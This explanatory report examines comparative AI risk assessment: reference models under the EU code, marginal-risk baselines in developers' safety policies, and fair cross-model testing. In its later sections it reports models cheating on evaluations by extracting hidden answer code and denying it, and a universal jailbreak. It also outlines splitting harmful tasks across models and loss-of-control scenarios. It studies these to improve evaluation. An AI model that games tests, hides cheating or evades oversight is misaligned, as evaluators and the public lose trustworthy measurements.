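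A developer could argue that B can serve as a reference, because it went through the assessment in the form the code prescribed for it and Appendix 2 does not expressly bar it. The reading that blocks chains fits the text better, but the AI Office could remove the doubt with one sentence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office may issue guidance on the code's concepts and will review the code at least every two years.

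The level of risk can rise even without chains. A much more capable new model can pass the full assessment and become the reference for later models. Nobody has to show that it is as safe as the old reference, so the protection comes from the fixed standard in the full assessment. A developer with several eligible references can also choose the riskiest one.

#### The exception for older models

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the code's assessment. The developer still needs visibility into it and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Apart from these conditions, the model may be accepted as a reference because it has caused no known disaster, which is the kind of acceptance Chen and colleagues warn about.

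The exception covers some fairly capable models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and, METR notes, took the precaution of treating it as possibly having reached a threshold for helping people make biological weapons. A new model with the same abilities but weaker safeguards should still fail the comparison, because the weaker safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk.

The appendix sets no end date for this exception, but it should matter less over time for the most capable models. A model far more capable than those of mid-2025 can't match the benchmark scores of a reference from that period, though smaller models still can. If chains were allowed, the exception would also let a long series of models start from one that never went through the code's assessment.

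#### Retesting a fixed reference

A fixed reference model's score can also change if testers measure it with better tools. Suppose a developer judged a model acceptable when it scored 40% on a hacking benchmark, and a new harness later raises its score to 55%. A new model that scores 52% in the same harness now looks weaker than the reference, but the developer accepted the reference on the assumption that it could solve 40% of the tasks.

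The comparison between the two models is fair, but both may still be too dangerous. The evaluator should reassess the reference model before using it again. Samwald and colleagues partly provide for this, because a major improvement in testing methods can require a developer to update its report if the improvement undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

### The same method in other industries

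French railway engineers use the principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. A 2003 French decree applied an equivalent requirement to new and substantially modified urban rail systems.

The Paris Metro's Line 1 is a practical success under that regime. Its operator installed platform doors, replaced the trains and completed the change to driverless operation in December 2012. A comparative rule can therefore allow a very different design, although this case does not show how much of the line's safety is due to the rule. GAMAB permits no overall deterioration, so it avoids the drift that a positive margin allows, but it lets engineers offset a higher risk in one part of the system with a lower risk elsewhere. The EU code is stricter on this point, since a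 model that is safer in biology gets no extra allowance for cyberattacks.

Medical device regulation is a documented case of comparative assessment failing. Under section 510(k) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold. That earlier device may have reached the market the same way, and the chain can start with a device sold before 28 May 1976 that never had a safety review.

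DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rub against each other, reached the US market this way without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the hip's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. Recalling a device does not automatically cancel the clearance of later devices that were cleared by comparison with it, so the EU code's six-month rule is stricter in this respect.

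Drug trials show how a margin can work well. The RE-LY trial, reported in *Dabigatran versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Connolly et al., 2009), compared the blood thinner dabigatran with warfarin, an older drug, in 18,113 people with an irregular heartbeat. To pass, dabigatran needed an upper confidence limit below 1.46 for the relative risk of a stroke or similar clot. The lower dose passed easily, with a limit of 1.11, and the higher dose prevented more strokes than warfarin.

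The researchers derived the 1.46 margin from earlier trials of warfarin-type drugs against control treatments. It was meant to ensure that dabigatran kept at least half of warfarin's benefit. Tying the margin to the effect of no treatment helps prevent "biocreep", the gradual loss of benefit that can occur when each new drug is compared only with the previous one.

For AI models, the closest equivalent to those earlier trials is a study in which one group of novices attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with a model's help and another group attempts it without. The Frontier Model Forum considers such studies too expensive to run on every model and suggests running them periodically, then applying the results to representative models. An evaluation body could use one study to set the margin for a reference model, and compare later models with that reference until a new study replaces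 it.

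## Using competitors' models as the baseline for acceptable risk

Under the EU code, a developer's reference model is usually one of its own. Several developers also have safety policies that let them consider competitors' models when deciding how strong their own safeguards must be. These developers reason that strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

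A developer makes this judgement before releasing its own model, but the competitor's model is usually public by then. The published evidence on the practice is mainly company policies and arguments about them, with few test results.

### Four possible baselines

Marginal risk is the risk with the new model minus the risk in the baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline the developer chooses. In the invented example below, the chance of a catastrophic biological attack within a year is 12 in 10,000 once the new model is available.

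| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A world without modern AI | 2 | 10 |
| The best models of 2023 | 3 | 9 |
| The time of the developer's last release | 8 | 4 |
| Today, with competitors' newest models | 11 | 1 |

A rule that no model may add more than 5 in 10,000 would block this model under the first two baselines and allow it under the other two.

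A baseline without modern AI captures all the risk that AI has added. A baseline that includes only the models of an earlier year captures nearly as much, and it stays fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this kind of baseline for the CB-2 threshold, and a footnote gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum points out two drawbacks of a fixed baseline: threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a developer that keeps the old standard may fall behind others that don't.

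The developer's own previous model is the easiest baseline to measure, but that baseline rises with each release. Competitors' models most closely reflect the options an attacker has today, but they are the hardest for the developer to test, and this baseline rises whenever any competitor releases a more dangerous model.

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines for marginal risk into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which type they use. They warn that under post-AI baselines, every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state their baseline and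 prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

In the example, a developer that reports only the last row would correctly say that its release adds 1 in 10,000. But readers would not learn that AI had already added 9 in 10,000, possibly in part through the developer's own earlier models. Once the developer has estimated both figures, reporting them would take little extra work.

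### What the safety policies allowed in 2025

GovAI, a nonprofit research centre in London, counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these references were indirect. Amazon, for instance, considered whether a model gives material help beyond publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why a competitor's weaker safeguards should affect their own. GovAI reports no case of a company lowering its safeguards for this reason.

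OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gained its section on marginal risk in April 2025. The section applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
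- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy was looser in one respect, because it could apply when a competitor was only "on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold. Anthropic argued that its contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic also promised to stay more cautious than the other developer. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities.

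The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed the company to lower its recommended level of security for a model's weights if the model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This version dropped a broader sentence from the February 2025 version, which said that the company's use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

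Meta's framework of February 2025 built the comparison into the threshold. A model counted as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies each release a model sufficient for the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could happen with the other one. GovAI found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

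Courts have faced a similar problem. GovAI describes a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mining company could claim that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

### The policies in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that unconditional promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the rewrite the most significant update so far. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to doing alone.

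Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, contains commitments that depend on competitors. The main ones concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
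| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor close behind with weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The policy has no entry for the last situation, where a competitor baseline matters most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this leaves the decision to its judgement. Both commitments also require strong or clear evidence about what competitors are doing, so uncertainty weakens them.

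If the risk from the industry as a whole is high and Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, even if the marginal risk is small.

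People disagree about how much the rewrite changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the rewrite, argues that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that moving from an unconditional to a conditional policy is a "massive" change. The earlier versions did contain an exception, but under them, lowering safeguards because of a competitor was a departure from an unconditional default, which the new policy doesn't have.

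Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The stated purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. This doesn't show that Anthropic considered itself far enough ahead to trigger its commitment, since the policy allows pauses for other reasons.

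OpenAI's conditions date from 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said on 28 May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind replaced its 2025 text with the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The Google DeepMind and Meta wording described above comes from their 2025 policies and may not reflect current ones.

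### The case for considering competitors

Suppose a company builds a classifier that blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model without one. Anyone the classifier turns away can use the competitor's model, so in the extreme case the classifier prevents no attacks. It still costs the company money and refuses some legitimate biologists, who may also switch to the competitor.

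A similar argument applies to pausing. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the total risk depends on many developers. If the careful ones stop and the others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

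A limit on total risk is hard for one company to follow, as the invented figures illustrate. If the acceptable total were 10 in 10,000, the existing risk of 11 in 10,000 would already exceed it, and holding back the new model would not bring the total under the limit. On this view, a developer should be responsible for how much its own decision changes the risk.

That is a good reason to calculate marginal risk against today's models. To justify weaker safeguards, a developer also needs to know a lot about the competitor's model and the people who might misuse either one.

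### Three things a developer has to establish

GovAI breaks the developers' argument into three steps. A developer must show that the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Developers struggle to assess even their own models' capabilities, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 showed. They know far less about a competitor's model, and public claims about that model may be exaggerated or come from tests that aren't comparable.

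Whether it is cautious to assume that a model is highly capable also depends on the purpose of the assessment. A company that overestimates its own model's abilities may add unnecessary safeguards, but if it overestimates a competitor's, it may remove safeguards that were needed.

A competitor's safeguards are hard to judge because some are invisible from outside. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a public service may conclude that it has no protection, although the company might detect the conversation and close the account soon afterwards. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret for security reasons. GovAI adds that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own safeguards, and may be biased towards thinking these are better than their competitors'.

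Moderate doubts at each step add up. If a company were 80% confident of each of the three conclusions, and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 51% chance of being right about all of them. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" the situation addresses this problem in principle, but its framework doesn't explain how to confirm it.

### Would attackers switch to the other model?

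For misuse, GovAI says the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

How much a company's safeguards reduce risk depends on whether attackers know about other models and can easily switch to them. If the safeguards stop a share *b* of would-be attackers, and a share *s* of those stopped would switch to an equally capable model with no safeguards, then the safeguards prevent a fraction *b*(1 − *s*) of would-be attackers from getting help.

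Suppose a model's safeguards stop 95% of attackers, but an unprotected model is available to everyone. If 95% of the stopped attackers would switch to the unprotected model, the safeguards keep only about 5 in 100 attackers from getting help, and the developers' argument is strong. If 30% would switch, the safeguards still keep about 67 in 100 from getting help.

GovAI considers both conditions questionable. Attackers may use the best-known model without realising that a less familiar one would help them more. They may also find the other model harder to run, especially if they have to download it and use their own computers. Experts are probably more likely than novices to find and use an alternative. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore weaker when the main concern is novices, as with thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1.

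#### Combining models

GovAI thinks the condition that attackers gain nothing from combining models is unlikely to hold. It cites *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which argues that an attacker can get more harmful results from several models than from any one of them. For instance, an attacker could give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong, well-protected model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses nothing.

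Two models with similar overall ability can also have different strengths. Suppose an attack requires two steps, and success at one doesn't affect the other:

| | Success at step 1 | Success at step 2 | Success at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's model | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| New model | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Best model for each step | 60% | 60% | 36% |

A developer that compared only the overall results would find the new model no more dangerous than the competitor's. But releasing the new model without safeguards would raise an attacker's chance of success from 12% to 36%. The marginal risk comes from using the two models together, so testing each model alone would miss it.

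Safeguards also have limited effect when an attacker combines models. If the attacker needs only innocent-looking help from the stronger model, that model's refusals may not prevent the attack. This supports the developers' point that one company can't control the total risk, but it is also a reason to test new models together with those already available. A single-system assessment that ignores other models could underestimate the danger too.

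### Accidents and loss of control

The developers' argument is much weaker for accidents, because people who receive dangerous health advice by accident did not seek out the model with the weakest safeguards, as an attacker can. Suppose a public service without safeguards would give seriously harmful advice in 1 of every million conversations, and a safeguard prevents 80% of these cases. Over 500 million conversations, removing the safeguard would increase harmful cases from 100 to 500. Those 400 extra cases would be additional harm even if a competitor had no safeguards, unless the same people would otherwise have used the competitor's model.

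GovAI compares this practice to an airline asking a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor has had more fatalities. The comparison fits accidents well but misuse less well, because an attacker blocked by one company can switch to another company's model, whereas a safe flight on one airline doesn't cause a crash on another.

Each additional dangerous model adds to the risk of loss of control, in which a model escapes human oversight. GovAI observes that if two models each have a 1% chance of causing such an event, releasing both could roughly double the probability compared with releasing one. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. For this kind of risk, then, a competitor's unsafe model is no reason to release another one.

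### Five developers with a 1% risk each

A rule that limits only marginal risk can permit a large total. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4.9%

| Number of developers | Chance of at least one disaster | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 point |
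| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 4 | 3.94% | 0.97 points |
| 5 | 4.90% | 0.96 points |

Each of the five developers would pass a rule that let it add up to one percentage point of risk, although the total is almost five times as high. The 4.9% total assumes that the risks are independent. If one model's failure made the others more likely to fail, while each developer's own risk stayed at 1%, the total would be lower. It could stay close to 1% if a shared flaw made all five models fail together. But interactions that created new dangers, such as models cooperating after an escape, would raise each developer's risk and could push the total higher.

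A competitor baseline becomes more lenient as the world becomes more dangerous. In an extreme example where five developers each have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the fifth adds only about 3 percentage points to the overall risk, because one of the other four would probably have caused a disaster already. The fifth developer therefore looks much safer than the first, even though it is just as reckless.

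Developers could also stay under the limit by splitting one large increase in risk into several small ones, which add up as they do in a chain of reference models. To prevent this, an evaluation body would have to limit the total increase over a fixed period as well as the increase from each release.

### Do OpenAI's conditions prevent an erosion of standards?

GovAI describes two ways competitor baselines could erode safety standards. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons strong safeguards and others quickly follow. In the "boiling frog" scenario, many small reductions in safeguards each seem acceptable, and nobody notices how much risk has accumulated.

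OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against a race. The company must keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's and announce any reduction, which gives governments and the public a chance to object. GovAI also suggests that a company that recognised a risk and later weakened its safeguards might face greater legal liability, because it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

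But being more protective than the weakest competitor may not require strong safeguards. If three companies' safeguards each block 95% of attacks and one company's rate falls to 20%, the condition that OpenAI's safeguards be "more protective" would allow the other two to fall to 21%. Only the requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk might stop them, and OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase. A public announcement could also give other companies a reason to weaken their safeguards, if their policies allow it.

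The conditions offer less protection against a gradual weakening of safeguards, because they apply to each adjustment separately and don't require OpenAI to add up its own past reductions or those of other companies. Companies could instead compare every adjustment with the safeguards in place on a set date and agree on a maximum total increase in risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognises this "risk creep" and regards the choice of baseline as an open question. One approach it mentions is for developers to keep their standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's and share enough about their safeguards to allow comparison. Sharing this information would help with GovAI's first two steps, but the ecosystem's standards can still fall. Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk makes a rising total easier to notice, although its policy sets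 no total at which the company must stop.

### Why open-weight models make the question harder

The case for a competitor baseline is strongest when an equally capable model's weights are freely available. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards through further training. A company then has less reason to spend heavily on protecting its own weights, since a thief would gain little from them. GovAI says the EU code appears to allow developers to consider open models when deciding on security, but finds it less clear whether they may do the same for safeguards against misuse.

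An open-weight model helps some attackers more than others. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the added misuse risk to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and technical skill. A public service with no safeguards could give the same help to a novice with a web browser, so the open model may be a fair baseline for well-resourced attackers but a poor one for novices. This could change if someone distributes a version with the safeguards already removed, or offers it as an easy-to-use service.

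The developer of an open-weight model may also justify a release by pointing to similar models that people can already download. If that judgement is wrong, the developer can't undo the release, whereas a company that weakens the safeguards on a public service can restore them when new evidence appears. An open-weight release also permanently raises the baseline for every later model. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set more conservative capability thresholds for further action on open-weight models. For the same reason, a developer that relies on competitors' models to justify releasing its weights needs a wider safety margin than one that relies on them to adjust a service it still controls.

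## Running the same tests on several models

A developer that cites a competitor's model in its own defence needs to know how the two models perform under the same conditions, as does an evaluation body that wants to check the claim. Running the same tests on both models can still favour one of them. Evaluators rarely have access to several developers' unreleased models at once, so most published comparisons include at least one model that was already public.

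### What has to be equal

Both models should face the same tasks, and neither should have seen them in training. Scale AI kept the DualChem questions private because models can learn widely distributed tests, the company's policy head told FedScoop. Shared tasks can still favor one model. For one test set, human attackers had searched for conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. OpenAI (2025) then replayed those conversations to Anthropic's Claude models, which may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

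Testers also have to use a fixed version of each model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The later one completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

An equal computing budget is hard to define. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on each task in its suite of short hacking tests. This keeps results comparable over time, and without the limit the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a meaningful score. But newer models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit understates their lead. In its network simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would still improve results. It plots progress against tokens used, which is more informative than a score at a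 single budget.

The number of attempts allowed per task can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt. With one attempt per task, A leads by 50% to 30%. With five attempts, B solves about 83% and A still solves 50%. The five-attempt result matters more if an attacker can easily keep trying.

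Two models should be compared either with safeguards off, to measure capability, or with their final safeguards on, to measure what the public will get. The second comparison is often impossible before release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that gets around the model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Any comparison based on the six-hour figure would therefore describe safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

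The tester needs similar access to each model and should put similar effort into eliciting its abilities. Equal hours don't guarantee this if the tester knows one model much better. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside assessors access to internal resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. A team with that much access to OpenAI's models but only public access to a competitor's would probably find more faults in OpenAI's.

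Gaps in evaluators' access to models may persist. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks on a rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the same people from examining two companies' models in equal depth. Some evaluators can't get access to a model at all. In September 2026, AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

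### The same harness for all, or the best one for each?

People who agree on all these conditions can still disagree about whether every model should use the same harness or each should use the one that suits it best, as it would in a commercial product.

The dispute became most intense over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation built to test how well AI systems learn. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, and an AI model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human.

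In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

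The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores differ in both harness and games, because Opus 5 was tested in the official harness on games that ARC Prize does not publish. There is no simple way to correct for the difference in games. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the unpublished games, but Sol did worse on them in the official harness.

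#### The arguments on each side

A shared harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, and it keeps out help from the people who build harnesses. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This suggests that most of the skill on the first game came from the builders.

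OpenAI replies that a shared harness isn't neutral if it withholds something a model relies on. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and runs them that way in its products. If a test removes this memory, customers learn little about what they will get, and an evaluation body may learn little about what an attacker could do.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument. He still rules out harnesses made for the benchmark, like the one in the Duke test, but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

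#### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize applied this compromise to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as OpenAI began to release the model. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

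| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

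The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the Provider Adapter scored 36 to 81 points higher than the Standard harness and always cost less. Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with the most reasoning.

ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance. Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Testers who waive a spending limit for one model should waive it for every model in the comparison.

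News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage made this comparison. In the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is far ahead either way, but the mismatched comparison puts the gap at 92 points instead of 55. If two models were closer, the same mistake could change which one ranks higher.

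When testers assess a single system for dangerous capability, the higher score is the relevant one, because an attacker can use whichever harness works best. A comparison is more reliable if testers run every model in both kinds of harness. If the models rank in the same order in both, the choice of harness doesn't matter much. If the order changes, testers have to say which conditions the ranking applies to.

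The problem will probably grow as evaluators test larger systems. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that a full system has more sources of variance than a model alone, and several interacting agents have more still.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when models run the same tasks in the same harness, their ranking can depend on how testers score cheating. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

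METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
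| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A score of over 270 hours would put Sol ahead of both, so its rank depends on the scoring rule.

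None of the three rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equivalent to hours of software work, although finding the loophole may itself be a sign of hacking skill.

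METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI. That is a reasonable judgement, but it relies partly on scores from the company being assessed, and OpenAI also had to approve the published report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

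Applying the same rule on cheating to every model is necessary but may not be enough, because testers may catch cheating more often in some models than in others. Suppose two models each solve 40% of tasks honestly and cheat on another 20%. If testers catch 90% of one model's cheating and half of the other's, the scores will be 42% and 50%, and the model that hides its cheating better will look more capable. Testers can't solve this by asking the models whether they cheated. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

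### Comparing models task by task

Even when the conditions are fair, a tester has to decide whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. Running both models on the same tasks helps, because some tasks are hard for every model. If a test happens to contain many of them, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than it would if each model had different tasks.

The variance of a score describes how much it would vary from one sample of tasks to another. For two scores *A* and *B*, the variance of the difference is:

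Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same tasks. It would be zero if each model had a separate random set of tasks.

Take two models that score 60% and 55% on the same 500 tasks, with a correlation of 0.6 between their results. The numbers of tasks that each solves would be about:

| | B solves | B fails |
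|---|---|---|
| A solves | 238 | 62 |
| A fails | 37 | 163 |

Models A and B both succeed or both fail on 401 tasks, so only the other 99 help to tell them apart. A alone succeeds on 62 of those, and B alone on 37.

If the tester ignored the pairing, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points:

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 500] ≈ 0.031

The 95% confidence interval for A's lead would then run from about −1 to 11 points, so B might be the better model. Taking the correlation into account reduces the standard error to about 2.0 points:

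√[0.031² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.0219 × 0.0222] ≈ 0.020

Here 0.0219 and 0.0222 are the standard errors of the two scores. The interval now runs from about 1 to 9 points, which is fairly good evidence that A is ahead. Without pairing, the tester would need about 1,250 tasks per model for the same precision.

Outsiders can do this calculation only if the tester publishes results for each task, or at least the four numbers in the table, rather than just two overall percentages. Pairing also doesn't remove bias. If the harness handicaps one model, a paired test will give a more precise estimate of a difference that still includes the handicap.

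### AISI's network attacks: 6 of 10 against 3 of 10

Large simulations are more realistic than short tasks, but they take longer, so testers run them fewer times. AISI's The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, undefended company network. In results from May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, while OpenAI had released a version of GPT-5.5.

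Mythos Preview succeeded in 60% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 30%, but with only ten runs each, the result is too weak to rank them. The 95% confidence intervals are about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.37, meaning that two equally capable models would show a gap at least this large in about 37% of such comparisons.

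The evidence is strong enough, however, to show that both models have reached a threshold that requires only that a model can complete such an attack at all.

If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, a tester would need about 42 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI's later Zero Energy simulation gives a rough idea of the cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run there took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. At $429 each, 42 runs would cost about $18,000. A government institute can afford that, and it can do the runs in parallel.

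Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. If one model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and another failed in all three of its runs, *p* would be about 0.002. This is why the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is convincing, while the ranking of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones is not.

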